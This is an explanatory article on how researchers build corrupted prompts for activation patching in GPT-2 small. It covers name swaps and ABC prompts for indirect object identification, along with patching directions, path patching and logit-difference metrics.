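# Designing corrupted prompts for activation patching on indirect object identification, greater-than and subject-verb agreement

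## What a corrupted prompt does in activation patching

Activation patching is a mechanistic interpretability technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on two prompts, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The clean prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt is an altered version in which some information the behaviour needs is different or missing. Researchers repeat the copying for many parts of the model to identify a circuit, the set of components and connections they think carry out the task.

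Researchers can corrupt a prompt in more than one way, even for a single task. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, noted that each paper tended to use its own method, and found that different methods gave different results. Much of the evidence about these differences comes from three small tasks and from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model small enough for researchers to test every component.

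### The three tasks

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They label the indirect object's name IO (here "Mary") and the two occurrences of the subject's name S1 and S2 (the first and second "John"). One way to solve the task is to find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's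 logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

In the greater-than task the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any continuation from 42 upwards is correct. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, filled this template with 120 nouns for things with a duration. GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits 1741 into two tokens, "17" and "41", but treats 1700 as one, so they left out all single-token years. On 10,000 prompts GPT-2 small put 81.7 percentage points more probability on valid end years than on invalid ones.

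In the third task, subject-verb agreement, the model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinets", since the subject is "key". The noun "cabinets" is an attractor, meaning a noun between the subject and verb that could mislead the model about the verb's number. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, tested six sentence structures on several sizes of GPT-2 and on two other models. Some sentences have nothing between the subject and verb, while others have adverbs or a phrase or clause containing another noun. Adverbs did little to weaken the model's preference for the right verb form, but attractors weakened it even when their number matched the subject's.

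### Three runs of the model

GPT-2 small turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later component adds its output. The components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at a single position. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. At the end, the model converts the sum at the last position into logits for the next token. A component's activation is the value it produces in a particular run.

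The clean prompt here is the sentence about John and Mary. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". In the clean run, the researcher feeds the model the clean prompt and stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds it the corrupted prompt and records the output, which now favours "John". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of a chosen component, say head 9.9, with the one stored from the clean run. All later layers then compute as usual on this mixture. If the output shifts back towards "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and affects the answer. Testing every head takes 144 patched runs for one pair of prompts, and researchers average the results over many pairs (500 in Zhang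 and Nanda's experiments on this task).

Changing one name for another is a case of token replacement, which swaps key tokens for similar ones and keeps the prompt's length and form. Zhang and Nanda call it symmetric token replacement; their standard example turns "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". Equal length matters because activations belong to positions. If the corrupted prompt were a token longer, the stored value for the tenth position would land on a different word. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that format and length stay fixed so that any change in the output is attributable to the altered information. A well-made replacement is also an ordinary sentence, like those in the model's training data.

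The procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a treatment's direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may improve a patient's health but also cause headaches, for which the patient takes aspirin, which also affects health. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the method to study gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. In their worked example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these probabilities to 2.4% and 31.5%, raising the ratio of "he" to "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. That change is the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set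 the neuron to the value it takes with "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the three-run form of the method and called it causal tracing. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle, and they corrupted the prompt with Gaussian noise instead of rewriting it. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one internal state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right.

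### Denoising and noising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching, denoising and noising. Denoising, which Meng and colleagues used, puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which Vig and colleagues had used earlier, puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and hence what it needs.

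Denoising and noising are different experiments, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case. Suppose that a component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply it with the right signal. Denoising either one alone achieves nothing, because the other is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. Now suppose that C needs only one of the two signals. Denoising either A or B restores the answer, but noising just one of them does nothing, because the other still works. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss both A and B in one of these two cases.

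Both arrangements occur in practice. The first arises when a later head depends on an earlier head's output, and the second when components duplicate each other's work. In a well-known case of duplication, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has heads that copy the indirect object's name to the output, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Such compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original component is still detectable but looks less important than it is.

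In denoising, the clean activation patched into a late component already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize" completely, whereas noising also identifies the head and both words, which the mechanism needs.

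In studying these three tasks, Wang and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues, and Finlayson and colleagues relied mainly on noising, whereas Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising when they compared ways to corrupt a prompt. When Zhang and Nanda's lists of important heads differ from the original ones, either the corrupted prompt or the patching direction could explain the difference.

### Path patching

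Overwriting a head's activation changes the input of every component after it, so an effect on the output may come from the head directly or through later components that use its activation. Path patching separates these direct and indirect effects by sending the replaced activation only along chosen connections and holding the others fixed. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the heads that act directly on the logits and, working backwards, the heads that act on those heads.

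Hanna and colleagues explain the technique with the MLP in layer 10. To measure its direct contribution to the answer in the greater-than task, they replaced what this MLP adds to the logits with what it would add on a corrupted prompt, while layer 11 still received the MLP's normal output. Any change in the answer must then come from the direct connection. By patching longer routes, they could test which attention heads matter because of what they pass to that MLP, which ordinary patching cannot determine.

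Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their illustration is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. One path runs through both layers, one through f₁ only, one through f₀ only, and one through neither. To test the claim that the path through both layers is unimportant, the researcher replaces the innermost x with the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean. If the output hardly changes, the claim holds. Researchers test a whole circuit the same way, by giving the corrupted input to every path outside it. They therefore use the corrupted prompt both to help find the circuit and, afterwards, to judge whether the circuit is enough.

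### Measuring the effect

In the indirect object task researchers usually score a patch by the logit difference (LD), scaled so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, where the names have swapped roles. A patch that raises the corrupted prompt's difference to 0 has an effect of (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5. A patch that lowers it to −4.2 has an effect of −0.1, which means the clean activation pushed the model further from "Mary".

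A score of 0.5, which here corresponds to a logit difference of 0, may mean that the component supplies half of the information in favour of "Mary", or that the model has lost track of both names. A patch that only destroyed the evidence for "John" would get the same score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this ambiguity and recommend checking each name's logit separately. The same patched output can also get different scores under different corruptions. If the corrupted prompt favoured neither name, its logit difference would be 0, and a patched logit difference of 0 would count as no restoration.

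Other metrics include the rise in the probability of the right answer from the corrupted run to the patched run, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole next-token distribution is from that of the clean run. A successful patch reduces this divergence. Zhang and Nanda favour the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. A head that raises every name's logit equally doesn't change the logit difference, which is appropriate when studying how the model chooses between two names. Components' contributions to a logit also add up, unlike their effects on probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

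Greater-than has many right answers and many wrong ones, so Hanna and colleagues use as their measure the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid years. For subject-verb agreement, Finlayson and colleagues use the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. The logarithm of this ratio is the logit difference with its sign reversed.

### Patching traces a difference

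Whatever the metric or the direction of patching, it can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If a component has the same activation on both, overwriting one value with the other changes nothing, so the measured effect is zero however much the behaviour depends on that component. For example, GPT-2 computes each position only from that position and those before it. When the two prompts differ only in the second "John", the activations over "When John and Mary went to the store" are identical in both runs. Patching them therefore has no effect, although the model could not answer without those words.

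The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines what patching tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations on this prompt encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that register the language, but may miss those that recall facts, which both sentences can share. A pair of prompts ending in "the city of" and "the country of" finds the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

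This selectivity is the method's main attraction. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carried, while a careful pair of prompts holds most of that information constant. However, patching can't reveal how the model handles whatever the pair holds constant. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts are about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led. Patching between them reveals components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country.

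Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, and warn that an explanation which holds on one set of prompts will not in general carry over to another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, similarly says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses two kinds, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, supplies a fixed corrupted prompt for every example to keep evaluation consistent, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). This makes scores comparable, but it also means that every entry is tested on the contrast that the designers chose. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) add that the choice of replacement values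 (zeros, averages or activations from another prompt) may also change the circuit that researchers recover for the same model and task, though they take this from earlier work and did not test it themselves.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers who are still exploring to change as little as possible between the prompts, since a small difference narrows down what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

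## Name swaps for indirect object identification

A name swap is a token replacement that changes which name appears where, or which name is repeated, without changing the rest of the sentence. An indirect-object prompt has only three name positions, so a researcher can list the possible swaps and work out from the sentences what each one changes. Swaps that look similar in the text can change different things inside the model, and patching with them gives different results.

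### What the names convey

Heimersheim and Nanda demonstrate with a sentence about John and Mary going to the store. It breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Four facts about the names could affect how a model completes the sentence: the names are John and Mary rather than another pair, John comes before Mary, John is the name that occurs twice, and some name occurs twice, whichever it is.

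GPT-2 small depends heavily on the repetition. Wang and colleagues showed this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the subject's name had the higher logit in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the logit difference was 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

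A name swap changes the prompt but still repeats one name. Researchers remove the repetition with ABC prompts, which have three unrelated names. The table below starts from the demonstration sentence. The first and second slots are the places before and after "and" in the opening clause.

| Prompt | Edit | Name that occurs twice | Slot where it first occurs | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | none (clean prompt) | John | first | Mary |
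| John and Mary … Mary | S2 replaced by IO | Mary (changed) | second (changed) | John |
| Mary and John … John | first two names exchanged | John (same) | second (changed) | Mary |
| Mary and John … Mary | names exchanged throughout | Mary (changed) | first (same) | John |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | new names, same pattern | Alice (new) | first (same) | Bob |

Replacing S2 with the other name alters one word but changes both which name is repeated and the slot where that name first occurs. Swapping the two names throughout alters all three names but changes only which one is repeated, because the repeated name is still in the first slot and again in the second clause. Swapping just the first two names changes only the slot. John is still the repeated name and Mary the right answer, but John now first occurs in the second slot.

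Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar table, but one label doesn't match its example. The label describes changing the names' positions while keeping the same subject and indirect object, which would give "Mary and John … John". The example is "Mary and John … Mary", where the subject has become Mary and the indirect object John, so following the label would produce a different experiment. Their note that the corruption traces the value of the indirect object but not its position fits the example, because the indirect object changes from Mary to John and stays in the second slot.

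The same table includes replacements that change only one name. "John and Alice … John" changes the indirect object's name, and "Alice and Mary … Alice" changes the subject's. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend these, along with changing both names, for finding where the model represents the names themselves.

### The heads that use this information

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published for GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads in seven classes. At a given position in the prompt, each head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies information, called the value, from each in proportion to its weight. The head computes these weights by comparing a query formed at the current position with a key formed at each of those positions.

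| Class | Heads | Position where active | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | word after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 (these four behave like name movers); 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 | last word | varies |

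Duplicate token heads at S2, the second "John", attend to S1, the first "John", and write information about its position. Induction heads at S2 obtain the same information in two steps. A previous token head first copies information about "John" onto the next word, "and", and the induction heads then attend to that word. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Here their output acts as a pointer to S1, though Wang and colleagues did not establish how. They describe heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 as "fuzzy" members of their classes because these heads' attention is more spread out.

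S-inhibition heads carry this information from S2 to the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model predicts a name. They give S2 an average attention weight of 0.51, and their output at "to" feeds into the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues used path patching to corrupt that connection for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object. The S-inhibition heads therefore normally suppress attention to the subject, hence their name.

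Name movers then attend to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of the name they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the model's early representation of a name through the part of each head that determines its output. More than 95% of the time, the name was among the five tokens this favoured most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate reduces the penalty for confident mistakes during training. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers and other heads compensated.

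Other small models have heads with similar roles. For Pythia-160M, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists three S-inhibition heads (6.6, 7.2 and 7.9) and four name movers, among other classes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that in that model too, a previous token head (2.6) supplies the signal that induction heads use to detect the repeated subject.

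### Six datasets for two signals

The S-inhibition heads attend to S2 and hardly at all to S1, yet they steer the name movers away from S1. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads pass on two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears. They also avoid the position where that name first occurred, whichever name is there, because the position signal identifies it. In an ordinary prompt both signals lead to the same choice, so observing the model on such prompts cannot distinguish them.

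To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues combined three transformations of the original sentences:

- The random name flip replaces both names with random ones and keeps the pattern, which makes the token signal irrelevant to the original names and preserves the position signal.
- The IO↔S1 flip exchanges the first two names, which preserves the token signal and inverts the position signal.
- The S2 replacement puts the indirect object's name in place of S2, which inverts both.

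Applying the last two together gives "Mary and John … Mary", which inverts only the token signal. Swapping the first two names after a random name flip gives "Bob and Alice … Alice", which makes the token signal irrelevant and inverts the position signal. With the unaltered sentences, there are six datasets, one for each combination of two position signals and three token signals.

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence, replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those from the altered sentence, and let the later layers recompute. This is noising by ordinary activation patching. They did not use path patching here because some backup and negative name movers depend on earlier heads of the same classes, and path patching would have held those interactions fixed. The table gives the resulting logit differences between the original indirect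 object and the original subject, with an example of the sentence that supplied the activations.

| | Original token signal | Unrelated token signal | Inverted token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position signal kept | 3.55 (John and Mary … John) | 2.45 (Alice and Bob … Alice) | 1.77 (Mary and John … Mary) |
| Position signal inverted | −0.99 (Mary and John … John) | −1.96 (Bob and Alice … Alice) | −3.16 (John and Mary … Mary) |

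The value of −0.99 comes from a sentence whose right answer is "Mary", as in the clean prompt, but patching from it made the model prefer "John". In the source sentence, the slot to avoid is the second one, which contains "Mary" in the clean prompt. Patching from "Mary and John … Mary", whose right answer is "John", left the model preferring "Mary" by 1.77. If the S-inhibition heads simply passed on the answer, these two results would have been reversed.

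The −0.99 result also shows that a corrupted prompt can be useful even when the model answers it just as it answers the clean one. The usual 0-to-1 scale fails here because the clean and corrupted logit differences are almost equal, so the denominator is close to zero. The unscaled logit difference still shows the effect.

Wang and colleagues summarised the six results with a linear formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

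S_pos is 1 when the position signal is original and −1 when it is inverted. S_tok is 1 when the token signal is original, 0 when it is unrelated and −1 when it is inverted. With both signals original, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, compared with a measured 3.55. With only the position signal inverted, it gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with a measured −0.99.

All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the average error to about 0.10. This constant could represent whatever favours the indirect object without passing through these four heads. The coefficients imply that position has a little over twice the influence of name identity.

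### Why one swap could not separate them

If Wang and colleagues had used only the S2 replacement, they would have seen the logit difference fall from 3.55 to −3.16 when they patched the four S-inhibition heads, and could have concluded that these heads carry most of the information that determines the choice. The altered sentence is an ordinary indirect-object prompt with the roles reversed, so a model running entirely on it should give about −3.55. The drop of 6.71 from patching four heads is therefore about 95% of the full reversal.

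But the drop could come from the position signal, the token signal or both. Inverting a signal flips the sign of its contribution, so the drop is twice the sum of the two contributions, which puts that sum at about 3.36. Either signal could account for all of it, or the two could share it in any proportion.

Exchanging the first two names isolates the position signal. It lowers the logit difference by 4.54, which implies a contribution of 2.27. This swap alone gives no evidence of a token signal, because John is the repeated name in both sentences. Exchanging the names throughout isolates the token signal and lowers the logit difference by 1.78, which implies a contribution of 0.89. The two drops add up to 6.32, close to the 6.71 from inverting both signals together. The linear formula assumes that the effects add, and testing this assumption requires a set of swaps.

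The random names also show whether losing the token signal has a different effect from reversing it. With position kept, making the token signal irrelevant lowered the result by 1.10, and reversing it lowered the result by another 0.68. With position inverted, the corresponding drops were 0.97 and 1.20. The drops are uneven, but in both rows an irrelevant signal gives a result between those for the original and reversed signals, as a linear effect would.

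### Where the position signal comes from

Wang and colleagues used the same corruptions to trace the position signal to earlier heads. Patching the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. These earlier heads therefore supply the position signal and very little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name more directly from S2, where it is part of the input.

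"Position" could mean a place counted from the start of the prompt, the distance between S1 and S2, or the order of the names. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which rules out a dependence on absolute position. However, the longer openings preserved both the distance and the order of the names, so the test could not distinguish between those two. They called the exact nature of the signals one of the most interesting questions their work left open.

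In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found part of an answer in the weights of GPT-2 small. Each head's output matrix is a sum of 64 components, each of which can write along only one direction in the residual stream. They measured how strongly each component of an S-inhibition head connects to the matrix that determines where name mover 9.9 attends, and found that one or two components dominated in each head. Deleting the strongest one usually weakened head 9.9's preference for the indirect object by 7–14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect by itself.

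They then replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along its dominant direction and varied the vector's size and sign. They used 200 prompts, half with the subject first and half with the indirect object first. The vector's sign determined whether head 9.9 attended less to the first name or the second, regardless of which was the subject. The vector came from the weights and contained nothing about John or Mary, so this direction carries only a position signal. Merullo and colleagues also found a three-dimensional subspace that indexes items in longer lists, which suggests that the model tracks order as well as or instead of distance.

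### Newer work with several name swaps

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, provides a public dataset in which each indirect-object prompt has eight corrupted versions. Seven use different combinations of three changes (new names, the exchange of the first two names, and the S2 replacement), and the eighth is an ABC prompt. The benchmark uses the ABC prompt to evaluate circuits and three of the name swaps to test whether a method can find the position and token signals separately.

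Mueller and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on GPT-2 small with new sentences and obtained:

logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 × S_pos + 0.768 × S_tok

The position signal again has more than twice the influence of the token signal, and the constant is close to zero. The result holds beyond the original 15 templates, though this test used the same model and the same four heads.

The dataset's example sentences are a more reliable guide than the description in an appendix, which swaps two labels. It says that replacing S2 inverts only the token signal, and that also exchanging the first two names inverts both the token and position signals. The examples show the reverse. Replacing S2 turns "Nick and John … Nick" into "Nick and John … John", which changes both the repeated name and the position where it first appears. The error seems confined to the description, because with the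 swapped labels, Wang and colleagues' four results without random names would give a position coefficient of about −0.1, far from the 2.005 that Mueller and colleagues report.

They also tried to assign each signal to particular heads by patching every subset of the four and comparing the outcome with the formula's prediction. For position, patching heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 gave the closest match, with a mean squared error of 2.45. They assigned the token signal to head 8.10, with an error of 2.82, but head 7.9 alone gave 2.80, so the data hardly favour one over the other. Merullo and colleagues also found a direction that carries position in head 8.10. A single head can write both signals along different directions, and Mueller and colleagues got lower errors, 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the token signal, when they searched for directions within the heads' outputs.

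Even these errors mean that predictions for individual prompts are typically off by more than 1.4 logits, which is larger than the token coefficient. Some of this error is unavoidable because the formula predicts only four values and real prompts vary around them. Mueller and colleagues invited others to improve on these results, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* records no submissions for the two variables.

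In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that position is a single signal with its sign reversed. Their method traces which earlier outputs cause each head to attend where it does in one run of the model, and it uses no corrupted prompts. They applied it to prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the first two names, and grouped the resulting circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for prompts with the subject first and one for those with the indirect object first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead.

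The input to head 9.9 differed sharply between the two GPT-2 groups. When the subject came first, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 used this feature to find the answer. When the indirect object came first, that feature could not identify the answer, and head 9.9 received more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues caution that the descriptions are only suggestive because a language model wrote them, but the grouping does not depend on them.

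The two swaps that invert the position signal, the S2 replacement and the exchange of the first two names, are also the ones that move a prompt from one group to the other. Patching with them puts activations from one order of names into a run with the other order, so the coefficient of 2.31 may combine several features that depend on order. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the two orders as separate datasets because important parts of the sentence change places between them. Analysing the orders separately would show whether the position effect is equally strong in each.

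The regression was necessary partly because an indirect-object prompt offers only two candidate names. Different signals often point to the same name, so researchers must infer each signal's contribution from average logit differences. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, avoided this problem in a related task by using more names. In their original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the corrupted prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the last token's residual stream from the corrupted run into the original run.

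Each possible mechanism should now produce a different answer. If the patched activation carries the position of the queried pair, the model should output "jam", from the second pair in the original list. If it carries the name Ann, the model should output "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it carries a pointer to the corrupted prompt's answer, the model should output "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer should remain "tea". "Pie" would also result if the activation already contained the finished answer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to exclude that possibility.

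They found all three mechanisms across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, position determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Some earlier studies used only two or three groups, for which position alone seemed sufficient. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reuses these prompt pairs to measure what share of a model's retrievals depends on position and what share depends on the entities themselves.

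## ABC prompts: three unrelated names

Every name swap leaves one name occurring twice, so patching with it cannot find components that only register that some name has occurred before. ABC prompts repeat no name. Wang and colleagues generated them from the same templates as their ordinary prompts, but drew three unrelated random names, A, B and C. For example:

- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
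- ABC prompt: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"

The two prompts have the same grammar, and they have the same length because every name is a single token. But the ABC prompt has no single right answer, because Carol could be giving the drink to either Alice or Bob.

Wang and colleagues averaged activations over many ABC prompts to get replacement values for mean ablation, and paired single ABC prompts with clean prompts for path patching.

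### Averages for mean ablation

A researcher can test whether the model needs a component by removing the component's contribution and measuring how well the model performs. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced each activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant. If a head outputs a different name on each prompt, the average no longer identifies any of them, but it still contains the information that the head outputs a name.

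Ordinary indirect-object prompts make a poor reference set because they all repeat a name. Suppose that a head at S2 outputs 1 when the current name has occurred before and 0 when it hasn't. Its average over ordinary prompts is 1, which is also its output on the prompt under study. Replacing its output with that average changes nothing, so the head would look useless however much the model depends on it. Its average over ABC prompts is 0, so using that average instead removes the signal. Wang and colleagues gave this reason for using ABC prompts. However, 0 is the head's output when no name occurs twice, so the replacement isn't neutral about repetition.

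Wang and colleagues also averaged activations separately for each template, because the averages are taken at each position and a position's grammatical role varies between templates. The third token is a name in "Then, John and Mary went to the store", the word "and" in "Friends John and Mary found a ring", and "lunch" in "After the lunch, John and Mary went to the store". Averaging across all three would mix these roles, so ablation would remove grammatical information along with the names. Within one template, each position has the same role in every prompt, so the average preserves it. To keep the positions aligned, they used only single-token words, chosen from 100 first names and short lists of places and objects.

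Averaging by template makes the choice of reference set matter even more. Each order of the first two names has its own template, so within a template the subject always first appears in the same slot. An average over ordinary prompts from that template would therefore also keep the position signal, which affects the answer more than the identity of the repeated name does.

### Paired prompts for path patching

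For path patching, Wang and colleagues paired each clean prompt with its own ABC prompt, which replaced the original names with three random ones, and copied activations from the ABC run. These activations carry information about the specific names in the ABC prompt. If a name mover head outputs "Alice" on the ABC prompt, patching it raises the logit of "Alice" in the clean run. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't include the "Alice" logit, so it reflects only the loss of "Mary".

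Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that mean ablation inserts an average activation that no input produces. They wanted to compare noising with denoising, which requires running the model on a corrupted prompt, so they used paired ABC prompts throughout their study of the same circuit.

To measure how one head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver), Wang and colleagues ran the model four times:

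1. They ran it on the clean prompt and stored the activations.
2. They did the same with the ABC prompt.
3. They ran the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the ABC run and every other head fixed at its clean value. The MLPs recomputed as usual. They recorded the input that the receiver would get under these conditions.
4. They ran the clean prompt a last time, gave the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measured the logit difference.

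Because the third run fixes all the other heads, the sender can affect the receiver only by routes that don't pass through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 prompt pairs.

### The search backwards from the logits

They began with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards through the model, using the heads from each step as the receivers in the next.

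| Receiver | Position of the sender | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | last word | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (lower the logit difference when patched); 10.7, 11.10 (raise it) |
| Queries of the name movers | last word | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 (new) |
| Keys of the induction heads | word after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 |

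In the second step, they tested the name movers' queries because the keys and values seemed less promising. The values appeared to just copy names, and the key for the indirect object forms before the repetition that determines the answer. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested all three inputs and found that the values mattered most and that no head had a significant direct effect through the queries.

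This search found 18 of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues found the other eight by combining path patching with mean ablation. When they ablated the three name movers, the model still performed the task almost as well, so they repeated the first step with those heads ablated. The backup name movers are the eight heads that now affected the logit difference by more than 2% and did not already belong to another class.

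To test the finished circuit, they kept each of its 26 heads only at the positions where it plays its role, 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They replaced every other head output with its average over ABC prompts. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the full model's performance. With averages over ordinary prompts, heads outside the circuit could still have signalled that a name was repeated, and the test would have attributed their contribution to the circuit.

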